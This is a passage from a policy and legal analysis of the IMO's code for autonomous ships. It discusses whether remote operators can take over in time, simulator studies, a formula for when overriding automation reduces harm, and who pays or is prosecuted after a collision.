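Ships meet few of these conditions. The container ship's navigation system does not coordinate electronically with the approaching tanker, and both ships rely on collision regulations that allow more than one correct action. The master often has minutes rather than seconds to respond. If the ship has no crew, nobody aboard can refuse a bad manoeuvre. The aviation rule is therefore a poor argument for letting a navigation system overrule a master who has a reliable link and display. Paragraph 16.5 of the Code rightly lets people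 take control immediately.

The aviation rule does support the Code's approach to the other two cases, a lost connection and a compromised centre. In all three, people decided beforehand which source the crew or ship would obey, and limited that priority to a particular situation. The aviation rule applies from the advisory until the pilot reports that the conflict is over. A designer can define a lost connection almost as precisely, with a time limit and a recovery procedure. But the Code sets no threshold for isolating a compromised centre and does not specify who may declare it safe again. An administration should require both details in the ship security plan before it approves a ship with nobody aboard.

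## Whether a remote supervisor can take over in time

A remote operator may have a working link, a secure control centre and a good override and still act too late. Paragraph 8.7.2 of the MASS Code aims for people to be always able and prepared to take over. Simulator experiments give some idea of how often they can meet that aim and why they fail.

### The Trondheim ferry experiment

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues tested 32 people, some navigators and the rest video gamers. Participants monitored one or three vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event, with or without a decision support system. Each person intervened twice, once after the automation had detected the event and handed over control, and once when they had to detect it themselves. They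 performed worse when they had three vessels to monitor, less time to respond or no decision support.

*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) uses data from the same experiment and describes the event in detail. The vessel was a digital copy of milliAmpere2, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a canal in Trondheim. When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry slowed to a stop to let it pass, which put the ferry in the path of a second boat. The participant had to switch to manual control and steer clear with a joystick. In the 20-second version, the second boat was only about 50 metres away when the danger began.

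The table gives the share of trials in which the participant took control before the collision was due.

| Ferries supervised | Warning from the system | With 20 seconds | With 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| One | No | 75% | 100% |
| Three | Yes | 75% | 100% |
| Three | No | 0% | 100% |

Some participants took over too late when they either supervised three ferries or received no warning, and all of them did when both conditions applied. A control centre would face both conditions whenever a navigation system made an error it did not detect, because the system would not send an alert. However, the result for both conditions together comes from a small number of trials. Participants with three ferries also had to watch fifteen boats instead of fewer than ten, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more ferries from that of more boats.

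Ten sessions ended in a collision before the participant took over, and three more ended in one afterwards. Cheng and colleagues counted a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still more than about 15 metres away, the combined length of a boat and the ferry. They used a statistical model to estimate the rate of adequate takeovers at 69% when participants had 60 seconds and 20% when they had 20 seconds. Everyone who had 60 seconds pressed the button to take over, but many pressed it when a boat was already too close.

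Veitch and colleagues report that longer monitoring bored people more but had only minor effects on their performance. Half an hour is short compared with a working shift, though, so the result is weak evidence about how someone would perform seven hours into a quiet night. The navigators did no better than the gamers, which supports the earlier doubt about whether a certificate earned on ships' bridges shows skill at remote supervision. But the test, a joystick manoeuvre in a canal at 3 knots, used little of what a navigator knows about weather, heavy ships and the collision regulations.

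The simulator study has other limits. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their virtual canal had less variety in boats and speeds than the real ferry would meet, and that people may act differently in a virtual environment. No lives were at risk, and volunteers probably expect something to happen during an experiment. Every test also required an intervention, so the results cannot show how often people take over needlessly.

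Like people in a simulator, remote operators work from screens, without what *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) calls "ship sense", including the feel of the ship's motion and the view outside. In this respect a simulator is more like a remote control centre than a bridge, so simulator findings about what people notice on a screen may carry over fairly well, though findings about fatigue or fear are less likely to.

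### One operator and several ships

The same review describes a "six-ships concept", in which one operator supervises up to six ships in open sea with little traffic. The operator inspects each ship for about ten minutes once an hour, so each goes about 50 minutes without close inspection. In that time, two ships approaching head-on at 15 knots each would close a gap of 25 nautical miles. A dangerous encounter could begin and end between inspections, so the operator would depend entirely on the alert. According to the review, it is difficult to monitor even one uncrewed vessel with current displays.

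There is still little evidence that one operator can robustly supervise several vessels. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025), a paper on detecting hazards with AI models that interpret images, reported no known published demonstration in realistic conditions as of December 2025. Massterly, a Norwegian operator of autonomous ships, has since reported supervising the Yara Birkeland, Marit and Therese at the same time from its control centre, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. That is encouraging, but a centre may have several people on duty, and a successful trial reveals little about takeovers unless more than one ship needs help at once.

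Newer experiments use more vessels but few people. In *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026), part of Japan's MEGURI2040 programme, a captain monitored four vessels from replayed data while wearing an eye tracker and heart sensors. This setup can show which ship the captain neglected, but not whether a takeover would have worked, because a replayed ship does not respond to the helm. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN had 12 naval professionals operate a simulated frigate and four uncrewed vessels over two days. A trial that short would probably miss a failure that happens one night in fifty.

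### A time budget for one encounter

The canal experiment involved small boats that could change course within seconds. The operator of a large ship gets more warning, but the ship also takes longer to respond. In a hypothetical case, two ships approach each other at 15 knots each, and the operator's alert sounds when they are 4 nautical miles apart. The gap shrinks by half a nautical mile every minute, which leaves eight minutes before they meet.

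| Step | Minutes used | Minutes left |
|---|---|---|
| The alert sounds | 0 | 8 |
| The operator notices it | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| The operator regains a picture of the situation | 3 | 4.5 |
| The operator decides what to do | 1 | 3.5 |
| The ship responds | 2.5 | 1 |

If the operator first spends two minutes on another ship, the manoeuvre takes effect a minute too late. Nobody has been careless, and the operator might have handled either ship comfortably if it had been the only one.

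A survey of 47 ships' masters gives some support to the three minutes for regaining situational awareness. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, September 2025) reports how long the masters said they needed to reach the bridge and understand a situation after a call from the watch officer. The average was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. In the most stressful calls they could remember, they had needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 available, close to the figures in the table.

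These times come from memory rather than measurement. They include the walk to the bridge, so they fit the planned ore carrier with an empty bridge better than an operator already at a desk. Some masters were also slower than the average. Nine of the 47 reported needing five minutes in an emergency, which would leave them a minute short instead of a minute to spare, and the longest answer, ten minutes, exceeds the whole time budget. Experience made almost no difference to the times they gave.

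An operator at a desk can be much faster. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites early experiments on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeovers take more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. If noticing, understanding and deciding together took only 20 seconds, more than five minutes would remain after allowing for the ship's response. But 20 seconds is a lower limit for taking control, and understanding a crowded strait would probably take longer. Any real time budget would also need to replace the 2.5 minutes for the ship's response with figures from that ship's own manoeuvring trials at the relevant speed and loading.

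How the operator learns of the problem also matters. In their most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters rated the watch officer's handover as effective, but only 18 rated the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as effective. An officer can tell the master that the other ship has ignored two radio calls, or that the steering has felt wrong since midnight, while an operator taking over a ship with nobody aboard has only the alarms and displays.

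A designer can give the operator more time by sounding the alert earlier or by slowing the ship. If the alert sounded at 5 nautical miles, the operator would have ten minutes. However, predictions of where ships will go are less certain at longer range, so the operator would also receive more false alerts, each of which takes attention from other ships. If the ship instead slowed automatically from 15 knots to 9 when it sent the alert, the ships would close at 24 knots and the operator would again have about ten minutes, ignoring the time it takes to lose speed. This would recover the two minutes spent on the other ship, but the slower ship would respond less strongly to its rudder.

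None of this helps if the link fails during those minutes. MARIN studied remote navigation on inland waterways and concluded that, without a reliable fallback, a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse to regain control in time. An administration could apply the same test at sea by asking the Company for a time budget for the busiest part of the route, with two ships in trouble at once, and refusing the extra ship if the result is negative.

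### Showing operators the system's reasoning

Regaining situation awareness takes up the largest share of the time available for a takeover, and better displays might shorten it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from a system for avoiding collisions and groundings. They tested whether "transparency", meaning displays that reveal how the system reaches its decisions, affected the navigators' understanding, workload and performance. Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports effects on situation awareness and task performance but none on mental workload. The thesis recommends showing operators how the system reaches its decisions, and the workload result counters the objection that the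 extra information would overwhelm them.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, got more mixed results when they added labels, diagrams and simulations to the display and tested them in a simulator on nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the additions that helped them predict what would happen next. But the additions did not improve every level of awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency toward passive decision-making.

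Such passivity is a sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. A clear display may encourage the habit by making a plan look well-founded. If the radar in the bay has missed the fishing boats, even a detailed display of the planned turn will look consistent, and the operator has to notice that the boats are missing from it.

For that purpose, a good view of the water may help the operator more than a good explanation of the plan. *Situation awareness by design*, from the Norwegian industry network Ocean Autonomy Cluster, describes a study of a remote workstation at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The study found that panoramic screens, spatial audio and intuitive controls substantially improved operators' awareness and reduced their mental effort. With such a workstation, the operator can look for fishing boats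 independently of the navigation system, provided the cameras do not share the system's fault.

### When an override reduces harm

An operator who takes over in time may still be wrong. Whether overriding reduces harm on average therefore depends on the mistakes of both the system and the human. The calculation is the same for any supervised system, including an AI agent, and needs five quantities:

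- *p* is the chance that the system's action is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that the human overrides a wrong action.
- *f* is the chance that the human overrides a right action.
- *L* is the harm done by a wrong action that nobody overrides.
- *C* is the harm done by overriding a right action.

Without an override, the expected harm per decision is *p* × *L*. With one, some wrong actions still get through, and the human spoils some right ones, so the expected harm is *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives the condition under which overriding helps:

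*p* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *C*

Suppose, again for illustration, that the operator overrides 70% of wrong actions and 5% of right ones. The table shows the results over 1,000 decisions, where each uncorrected wrong action counts as one unit of harm.

| | System wrong 10% of the time, equal harms | System wrong 2% of the time, equal harms | System wrong 2% of the time, mistaken override does a tenth of the harm |
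|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions overridden | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Right actions overridden | 45 | 49 | 49 |
| Harm prevented | 70 | 14 | 14 |
| Harm caused | 45 | 49 | 4.9 |
| Net effect | 25 units less harm | 35 units more harm | 9.1 units less harm |

The operator is equally skilled in all three columns. Overriding does more harm than good in the middle column because a better system gives the operator fewer mistakes to correct and more correct actions to spoil. If a mistaken override does as much harm as an uncorrected system error, overriding stops helping once the system is wrong less than about 6.7% of the time. If a mistaken override does only a tenth as much harm, overriding helps until the system's error rate falls to about 0.7%.

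The values of *h* and *f* would have to come from experiments, and the Trondheim study supplies only part of what is needed. Its timely takeovers give a rough upper limit for *h*, because an operator who takes over too late prevents nothing. When operators supervised three ferries and had 20 seconds to take over without warning, that limit was zero, so the override could not be useful whatever the other values were. Those operators had too little time, which is one of the requirements for meaningful human control that safety researcher Gunhild Sætren lists, along with awareness and authority, in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance*. She says such control is "not just a symbolic emergency button".

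Measuring *f* requires trials in which the system is right and the participant could wrongly intervene. The *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* describes a suitable method from signal detection theory, which sorts responses into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The rate of hits is *h*, and the rate of false alarms is *f*. A control centre that tests people only in emergencies can measure *h* but not *f*, and may hire or promote people who take over every time.

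#### Why the right to halt can outlast the right to steer

Turning a ship by mistake can do more harm than halting it by mistake. A needless turn may put the ship in front of another one, which can be as harmful as the error the turn was supposed to correct, while needlessly slowing a ship in open water usually delays it by a few minutes. As navigation systems improve, there may therefore be a long period in which taking over the steering does more harm than good on average but halting the ship still helps. In the example, this period lasts while the system's error rate falls from 6.7% to 0.7%.

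Halting also requires less knowledge than steering. To steer, the operator needs to know which course is safe, and may need the full three minutes to find out, whereas knowing that something is wrong can be enough to halt. The operator in the bay who sees fishing boats ahead can slow the ship before working out how to get round both them and the tanker.

Stopping a ship does not correct every error. If halting prevented the harm in only half as many cases, *h* would fall from 70% to 35%, but the halt override would still help at an error rate of 2%. It would lose its advantage if stopping were dangerous in itself, as it was for the ferry in Trondheim. A right to halt at sea should therefore mean a right to send the ship into the fallback state approved for those waters, which may mean continuing slowly.

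Paragraph 16.5 of the Code does not make this distinction and provides for taking over navigation as a whole. That is sensible while nobody knows the error rates of these systems well enough to justify a restriction. If experience shows that operators often spoil good manoeuvres, a Company could change its instructions without changing the equipment, so that operators may halt on suspicion but take over the steering only when they have an up-to-date picture. Aviation already restricts steering in one narrow case by forbidding pilots to manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory.

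### What the formula leaves out

The operator's reliability is fixed in the formula, but it probably falls as the system improves. Someone who has watched a navigation system make 500 correct turns has good reason to trust the next one and will be slower to notice if it is wrong, an effect called automation bias. Suppose that at an error rate of 2% the operator catches only 20% of wrong actions instead of 70%. Over 1,000 decisions, the override then prevents 4 units of harm and causes 4.9, even with the lower harm assumed for a mistaken halt, so halting can also do more harm than good.

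Loss of skill has a similar effect over a longer period. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects that operators of mature systems will seldom need to intervene and will lose both their skills and their ship sense. An intervention that seems unnecessary may therefore have some value as practice. Drills in a simulator or on quiet water would provide the same practice at less risk, and would also show the Company when *h* had begun to fall.

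The chance of catching an error also depends on its cause. It is lowest when the same sensor fault has misled both the system and the operator, so an average *h* from ordinary trials may be too optimistic. Using average harms also hides the difference between an operator who fails to prevent ten scrapes against a quay and one who fails to prevent a single collision with a ferry.

Incentives change the operator's behaviour even when the equipment stays the same. In April 2026, Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Will captains hesitate to intervene in autonomous ferry operations?* described the contract for automated ferries between Lavik and Oppedal in Norway. The ferry company must log every manual override and may face penalties of up to 240 million Norwegian kroner if it misses its automation targets. From 2027, the ferries must run without human intervention for at least 10% of departures and for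 five consecutive days. By 2034, these targets rise to 80% and 20 days.

Asbjørn Lein Aalberg, a safety researcher at NTNU, accepts that crews will act when the danger is clear, but fears that penalties will make them wait longer when it is not. The formula partly supports both him and the authority that wrote the contract. If penalties cut needless overrides from 5% to 0.5% and useful ones only from 70% to 50%, they would reduce harm. Overriding would then help at an error rate of 2%, even if needless overrides and uncorrected errors did equal harm. But an operator in doubt does not yet know whether an override is needed, so a penalty that applies to both kinds may reduce useful overrides just as much. Operators who go a long time without intervening also get less of the practice they need.

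A better contract would use the arbitrators' test from the Hill Harmony case, exempting any override for which the operator had a rational ground at the time. Without that exemption, an operator may cost the company money by intervening or be blamed for an accident after holding back. Ole Andreas Alsos, who heads NTNU's Shore Control Lab, says the maritime sector tends to hold the captain responsible even when technology or the organisation contributed.

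## Who pays and who is punished after a wrong decision at sea

A court may send a master to prison for a bad decision, but the shipowner usually pays for the damage because a ship can do far more harm than any master could afford to repair. The MASS Code covers command and leaves payment to older treaties and national law. Many of those rules make the owner pay only if somebody was at fault, which is harder to prove when software made the mistake.

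In this field, "shipowner" means whoever runs the ship commercially, often the same firm as the Company. Comité Maritime International (2024), an association of maritime lawyers, uses the word that way in a paper for the IMO's Legal Committee. The rules on who pays depend on the kind of damage.

| Damage | Main rules | Does the victim have to show fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision between ships | 1910 Collision Convention | Yes |
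| Spill of a tanker's oil | 1992 Civil Liability Convention | No |
| Spill of another ship's fuel | 2001 Bunkers Convention | No |
| Cost of removing a wreck | 2007 Nairobi Convention | No |
| Ship striking a quay or bridge | National law | Usually |

### Sharing the blame for a collision

Under the 1910 convention, each ship is liable in proportion to its share of the fault. If both ships were at fault but a court can't work out the shares, they split the liability equally. If the collision was an accident or its cause is unknown, each side bears its own loss.

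The treaty refers to the fault "of the vessel" without mentioning a person. Comité Maritime International's *Report of the CMI IWG Sub-Group on MASS and Collisions* (2025) records two meetings at which maritime lawyers discussed whether those words fit autonomous ships. The lawyers generally thought the words did fit, and that a court could find a vessel at fault without identifying a negligent person. Legal systems descended from the Napoleonic Code already accept that a thing can be at fault, in the sense of being defective. In most countries, however, fault still means human negligence, so courts in different countries could apply the same treaty to the same software error and reach opposite results.

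The lawyers also considered how careful an autonomous ship must be. One suggestion was to ask what a "reasonable MASS" would have done, possibly using the MASS Code as a guide. Da Luz likewise expects that how administrations apply the Code may shape what the industry treats as reasonable. A voluntary recommendation could then help decide a claim for damages. For example, an owner whose only override was a button on the navigation system's touch screen would struggle to explain why the ship lacked the independent override recommended in paragraph 16.5.

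A country can't presume that the autonomous ship is to blame, because article 6 of the 1910 convention rules out legal presumptions of fault. A judge may still infer fault from strange behaviour, such as a sudden turn in open water with nothing nearby. That inference would be hard to draw in the bay, where both turning and slowing down were reasonable.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Act now, not later* argues that the existing rules assume a human decision-maker and do not fit well when a ship navigates by algorithm. This is only partly convincing, because the MASS Code keeps a human master for every ship, and a court can ask what that person did. The rules fit worst when a ship hits something even though the master and the operator both acted sensibly. The problem can also arise without advanced technology. The Comité's lawyers gave the example of a ship that may run on autopilot without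 a lookout as long as its radar shows nothing within five nautical miles.

### Remote operators, software and the owner

Owners are liable for the faults of people who work on their behalf (vicarious liability). According to Comité Maritime International, this would normally include a remote operator, wherever the operator sits and whether or not the operator is called a master. An operator employed by a separate management company is not the owner's servant in the usual employment-law sense, but that will rarely free the owner from liability. A harbour pilot isn't the owner's employee either, yet article 5 of the 1910 convention makes the ship liable for a collision caused by the pilot's fault, even where the law requires the ship to carry a pilot. It would be strange to treat owners more leniently for faults at a control centre they chose themselves.

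The owner may then try to recover the money from the control centre under their contract. Some national laws, however, make an owner liable for a contractor's mistakes only if the owner has some insight into the work or control over it, so the owner might argue that it isn't liable if the centre runs under its own safety management system.

In most countries, a software error is not in itself the shipowner's fault, because software makers are usually too far from the ship's daily operation for the owner to be liable for their mistakes. The owner can be at fault, however, for ignoring a warning from the maker, failing to install a correction or sending the ship outside its operational envelope. The Comité's paper also considers holding owners to a strict duty to choose, test and supervise the technology, but objects that this might demand more knowledge than a shipowner can realistically have.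 That objection is strong if the flag administration's surveyors also missed the flaw, but weak if the operators had already reported it three times.

Liability is even harder to assign when a data link fails, because the owner and operator may not have been able to foresee the failure or even choose the satellite network. Some of the Comité's lawyers thought such failures might account for a large share of collisions involving autonomous ships. Under the treaty on international road haulage, a haulier cannot escape liability by blaming a defect in the truck. That rule offers a model for collisions at sea, which have no equivalent.

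### A limit set by the ship's size

Even an owner who is plainly liable may not have to pay in full. The Convention on Limitation of Liability for Maritime Claims (LLMC) caps the total payable for most claims from one incident, based on the ship's tonnage. *Pushing the Limits* (Carey, 2024) quotes the English judge Lord Denning, who conceded that there was "not much justice" in limitation and defended it as public policy. The usual argument is that without a cap, insurers would refuse to cover ships or charge so much that sea freight would become far more expensive.

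An owner loses the cap only by personally causing the loss on purpose, or recklessly and with knowledge that such a loss would probably result. If the owner is a company, its senior managers must have acted this way, so the owner keeps the cap when only an operator was reckless. Carey calls the limits almost unbreakable, and thinks they will be completely so when AI makes the decisions, because it will be impossible to find fault. This slightly overstates the case, because fault could still be found with managers who read a report that the system does not detect small boats and decide to send the ship through a fishing fleet anyway.

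The right to limit liability covers owners, charterers, managers, operators and salvors, and anyone for whose faults an owner or salvor is responsible. Makers of navigation systems do not have this right, and it is unclear whether control centres do. Carey doubts that an independent centre would always have enough control to count as a ship's "operator", a term the English Court of Appeal interpreted narrowly in the *Stema Barge II* case of 2021. But if the owner is liable for a centre's mistakes, the centre should be able to limit its liability on that ground instead. Carey wants the law to make the right explicit, so that victims can count on the centre having insurance.

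The cap applies separately to each "distinct occasion". If one faulty update causes two ships that are run from the same centre to hit other vessels ten minutes apart, the victims will argue that there were two occasions and the owners that there was one. Carey expects such disputes to become more common as single centres monitor whole fleets.

### Oil spills, where fault does not matter

If the container ship in the bay spills its own fuel, fishermen whose nets are ruined can claim compensation without proving that anyone made a mistake. The Bunkers Convention makes the shipowner strictly liable and requires ships above 1,000 gross tons to be insured for this, and victims may claim directly from the insurer. A similar system covers oil from tankers. The owner has a few defences, such as an act of war or a government's failure to maintain lights and other navigational aids. The Comité Maritime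 International assumes that these treaties apply unchanged to autonomous ships. That seems right, since nobody has to decide whether the operator or the software was to blame.

To keep claims simple, the tanker convention generally bars victims from suing the crew, pilots and others who work for the ship. It doesn't mention remote operators, so it's unsettled whether they share that protection.

Compulsory insurance also works only if the insurer is sound. LISCR (2026), which manages Liberia's ship registry, reports that in April 2026 the Legal Committee discussed a sunken ship whose victims could not effectively enforce their insurance claims. The committee also heard that some registries lack the capacity to check insurers properly. At the same session, four States ratified the treaty on hazardous and noxious cargoes, which extends strict liability and compulsory insurance to many chemicals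 and should enter into force in November 2027.

No such worldwide treaty covers collisions, but the EU requires ships of 300 gross tons or more to have insurance for maritime claims when they enter its ports.

### One collision, two mistakes

Suppose the container ship, which measures 20,000 gross tons, hits the tanker and causes 60 million dollars of damage to it. To keep the sums simple, the container ship is undamaged, nobody is hurt and no oil escapes. A court puts 70% of the blame on the container ship and 30% on the tanker, whose lookout was poor. The tanker's owner therefore has a claim for 42 million dollars.

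The limit comes next. The current LLMC amounts, in force since June 2015, are in special drawing rights (SDR), a unit of account that the International Monetary Fund bases on five currencies. For property damage, the cap is 1.51 million SDR for a ship of up to 2,000 tons, plus 604 SDR for each further ton up to 30,000:

1,510,000 + (18,000 × 604) = 12,382,000 SDR

At an assumed exchange rate of $1.40, that is about $17.3 million. A separate cap for deaths and injuries is twice as high.

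The same collision can follow from opposite mistakes. In one version, the navigation system's turn would have taken the ship safely behind the tanker and clear of the fishing boats, but the operator cancels it and slows down. In the other, a software fault makes the system misjudge the tanker's speed, and the operator doesn't intervene even though the radar display shows the correct speed for four minutes.

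| Who bears the loss (millions of dollars) | Operator overrides a correct system | Operator leaves a faulty system alone, maker pays nothing | Operator leaves a faulty system alone, maker pays the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker's side, for its own share of the blame | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Tanker's side, because of the limit | 24.7 | 24.7 | 0 |
| Container ship's side | 17.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| Maker of the system | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |

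Each "side" includes its insurers, who will normally pay most of the bill. The container ship's owner pays the same amount in both versions because the operator made a mistake in each. The tanker's owner bears 42.7 million dollars in the first version, although the court found the tanker only 30% to blame. In the second, a claim against the maker might recover the missing 24.7 million, because the maker has no right to limit its liability. Under some national laws, the maker would owe only its own share. If that were half of the 42 million, the tanker's owner would still be 3.7 million short.

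The container ship's owner reaches the limit at about 29% of the blame and pays nothing extra for any larger share, up to 100%. Whether the operator's mistake deserves 50% or 80% of the blame therefore makes no difference to what that owner pays.

The tanker's owner does worst if nobody on the other side was negligent. Suppose the radar display was also wrong, and the operator had as little chance to intervene as the volunteers in Trondheim who supervised three ferries without a warning. Where fault means human negligence, the container ship's owner may owe nothing, and the tanker's owner then bears the full 60 million unless the maker is liable. That outcome could violate the principle from which the Comité's paper starts, that victims of autonomous ships should be no worse off than victims of ordinary ones.

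### Claims against the maker

An owner who has paid 17.3 million dollars for a collision caused partly by bad software will want the software's maker to contribute, and the obvious basis for a claim is the purchase contract. No treaty governs such contracts, and suppliers commonly cap their liability in them, sometimes at little more than the price of the equipment. An owner with several ships on order has the bargaining power to refuse such a cap. Someone who buys a ship second-hand may have no contract with the maker.

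The tanker's owner has no contract with the maker either, and would have to sue for negligence or under product liability law. The 1910 convention does not prevent this. Comité Maritime International notes that claimants could already sue this way after conventional collisions but hardly ever do, possibly because such cases are hard to win. The claimant has to find the defect, show that it caused the collision, and show that it came from the maker rather than from poor maintenance. In some countries the time limit for suing may also have expired if the programmer made the error years earlier.

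The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier, but mostly for other people. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants don't have to prove negligence, and courts can order a maker to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, courts may presume it once the claimant has shown that it is likely. The maker cannot exclude this liability by contract.

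But only natural persons can be the injured party under the directive, and it does not cover damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. Neither the tanker's owner nor the container ship's owner could use it to recover the cost of repairs. If the ship ran down a fishing boat, the fisherman's family could claim for his death but not for a boat he used only for work. An insurer that had compensated the family might be able to take over their claim, which gives the ship's side a limited way to recover money from the maker. Systems on the market before the deadline stay under the older rules.

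### Why the logs matter

The tanker's owner recovers either 17.3 million dollars or 42 million, depending on which version of the collision the lawyers can prove. The two versions look alike from outside, because a container ship failed to keep clear of the tanker in both. They differ in what the system detected, what it displayed and when the operator pressed the override.

Paragraph 9.10 of the IMO text recommends logging enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operations and automated decision-making where applicable. The flag administration and marine investigators should receive the data on request. Under paragraph 10.5, it should be possible to trace software to the organisations that developed, deployed or operated it. Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026) predicts that such data will overtake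 interviews with the master and crew as evidence. That seems right for a ship with nobody aboard. Interviews were never very reliable anyway, as when the officers of the Manawanui sincerely reported a thruster failure that had not happened.

To judge an override, an expert needs more than a log of what the ship did. Showing that the cancelled turn would have worked also requires the system's planned track and its predictions for the tanker and the fishing boats. The phrase "automated decision-making processes" should include abandoned plans, but a designer short of storage might read it more narrowly. An administration could remove the doubt by asking for the system to keep every overridden plan.

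The data must be kept for at least 30 days, while a claimant under the 1910 convention generally has two years to sue. Someone will save the data at once after a serious collision, but older records are more likely to be lost. If the system had misjudged the speed of tankers on four earlier voyages, those logs would help to show both that the software was defective and that the Company should have known, but the Company may have deleted them under an ordinary schedule.

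The list of those who should receive the data also omits the tanker's owner, who would have to ask a court to order disclosure. The Comité's sub-group suggested rules for disclosing documents after collisions involving AI, and agreed that investigators need systems whose decisions they can explain. Until such rules exist, the party holding the best evidence will often have the most to lose by disclosing it.

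### Prison for the master

Insurance can pay for a damaged ship, but its officers can still go to prison. On 25 July 2020 the bulk carrier Wakashio ran onto a reef off Mauritius after its master steered close to shore for a phone signal. Many of the crew had been aboard for months because of the pandemic. The ship broke up and spilled about 1,000 tonnes of fuel oil. According to Carey, a court sentenced the captain and the chief officer to 16 months in prison, while the owners set up a fund in Mauritius to limit their liability. As with the master of the Prestige, the criminal penalty fell on individuals who could never have paid for the clean-up.

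Carey suggests that a fully autonomous ship would have avoided the accident, since it would have no reason to seek a phone signal. That may be true, but a remote master could still be prosecuted over a different accident. The Code makes the master responsible at all times, and a prosecutor may quote that paragraph. Doing so would misuse the text because, as da Luz points out, the Code deals with operational responsibility and does not determine criminal liability. Most serious offences also require some personal fault, so a master whose screens showed nothing wrong should have a defence, though a court might not accept it after a large oil spill.

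Remote command makes it harder for a coastal State to arrest a ship's master. Mauritius could detain the Wakashio's officers because they were in the country. If a master in Oslo ran an uncrewed ship onto the same reef, Mauritius could seize the ship but would need Norway's cooperation to try the master. For collisions on the high seas, article 97 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea allows only the flag State, or the person's own country, to prosecute the master or anyone else "in the service of the ship". That phrase probably covers a remote operator employed by a contractor, though the drafters did not have remote operators in mind.

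Governments have tried to improve the treatment of accused seafarers. IMO's *Legal Committee, 112th session (LEG 112)* (2025) reports the adoption of guidelines on due process, arbitrary detention, wages and medical care. A year later, according to LISCR, the IMO's Secretary-General said serious cases persisted, including long imprisonment without a fair trial. A remote operator who has never been aboard may not count as a seafarer, and would then have to rely on the protections of ordinary criminal procedure.

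### Three proposals, and a different rule for cars

The Comité Maritime International's sub-group concluded that courts could apply the 1910 convention to autonomous ships by interpreting it more progressively. If governments want to change the text for other reasons, they could address these ships at the same time. The Comité's *CMI International Working Group on the Review of the Collision Conventions* describes work on an update, most likely in the form of a protocol. Interpretation would probably be enough for both versions of the collision in the bay, where the operator was at fault, but it is much less reliable when nobody is at fault.

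Strict liability for the more autonomous ships, which one State raised in May 2026, would close that gap. Its supporters can argue that whoever introduces a risk for profit should pay for the harm that results, and that victims cannot be expected to find a bug in someone else's software. Opponents reply that the rule would punish owners for investing in technology that may be safer, and would be unfair when the conventional ship caused the collision. Reducing the payment by the victim's share of the fault would answer the second objection. But strict liability for collisions contradicts the 1910 convention, which is based on fault, so the States bound by the convention would have to amend it.

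Strict liability with the present cap would also help victims less than it seems. If nobody on the container ship's side was negligent, the tanker's owner would get 17.3 million dollars instead of nothing, but 42.7 million would remain unpaid.

A third approach puts more of the cost on manufacturers, who can best correct defects. Their liability is uncapped, which appeals to victims but alarms the manufacturers' insurers. Comité Maritime International adds that the shipowner, who benefits from the technology, might then escape liability. A better arrangement, based on the pollution treaties, would have the owner's insurer pay the victim first and then seek to recover the money from whoever caused the failure. An insurer is also better able than a fisherman to demand logs and hire software experts.

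British law already does something similar for cars. Under a 2018 act, the insurer compensates people injured by a car that was driving itself, and can then claim from the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also covers punishment. It makes an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, responsible for how the vehicle drives. The person in the driving seat, called the user-in-charge, cannot be prosecuted for most driving offences while the system is driving, but loses that immunity if the car signals them to take over and they don't do so in time. The company can be fined, and withholding safety information from the regulator can be a crime. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027.

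The British rule, if applied to the bay, would treat differently two mistakes that maritime law treats alike. An operator who wrongly overrode the system would be driving and could be prosecuted, while one who left a faulty system alone would be immune, provided the system had not signalled for help. That immunity would reward inaction by a professional whose job is to catch the system's errors, much as the penalties for manual overrides in the Norwegian ferry contract might, though it is sensible for a commuter who has been told that the car will drive itself. Ships also have no obvious equivalent of the authorised company, because several suppliers may provide the sensors, the navigation software and the data link. The duty to give regulators honest safety information would transfer to ships more easily than the immunity.

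The IMO has not chosen among these approaches. In April 2026 the Legal Committee agreed a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships but declined to set up a working group for its next session. According to LISCR, the committee considered a group premature until the Maritime Safety Committee had made further progress on the Code. The Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code a month later and invited the Legal Committee to note it. The open questions include what a lost connection means for liability, which the joint working group passed on in 2024.

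## Who commands an AI agent today and who answers for it

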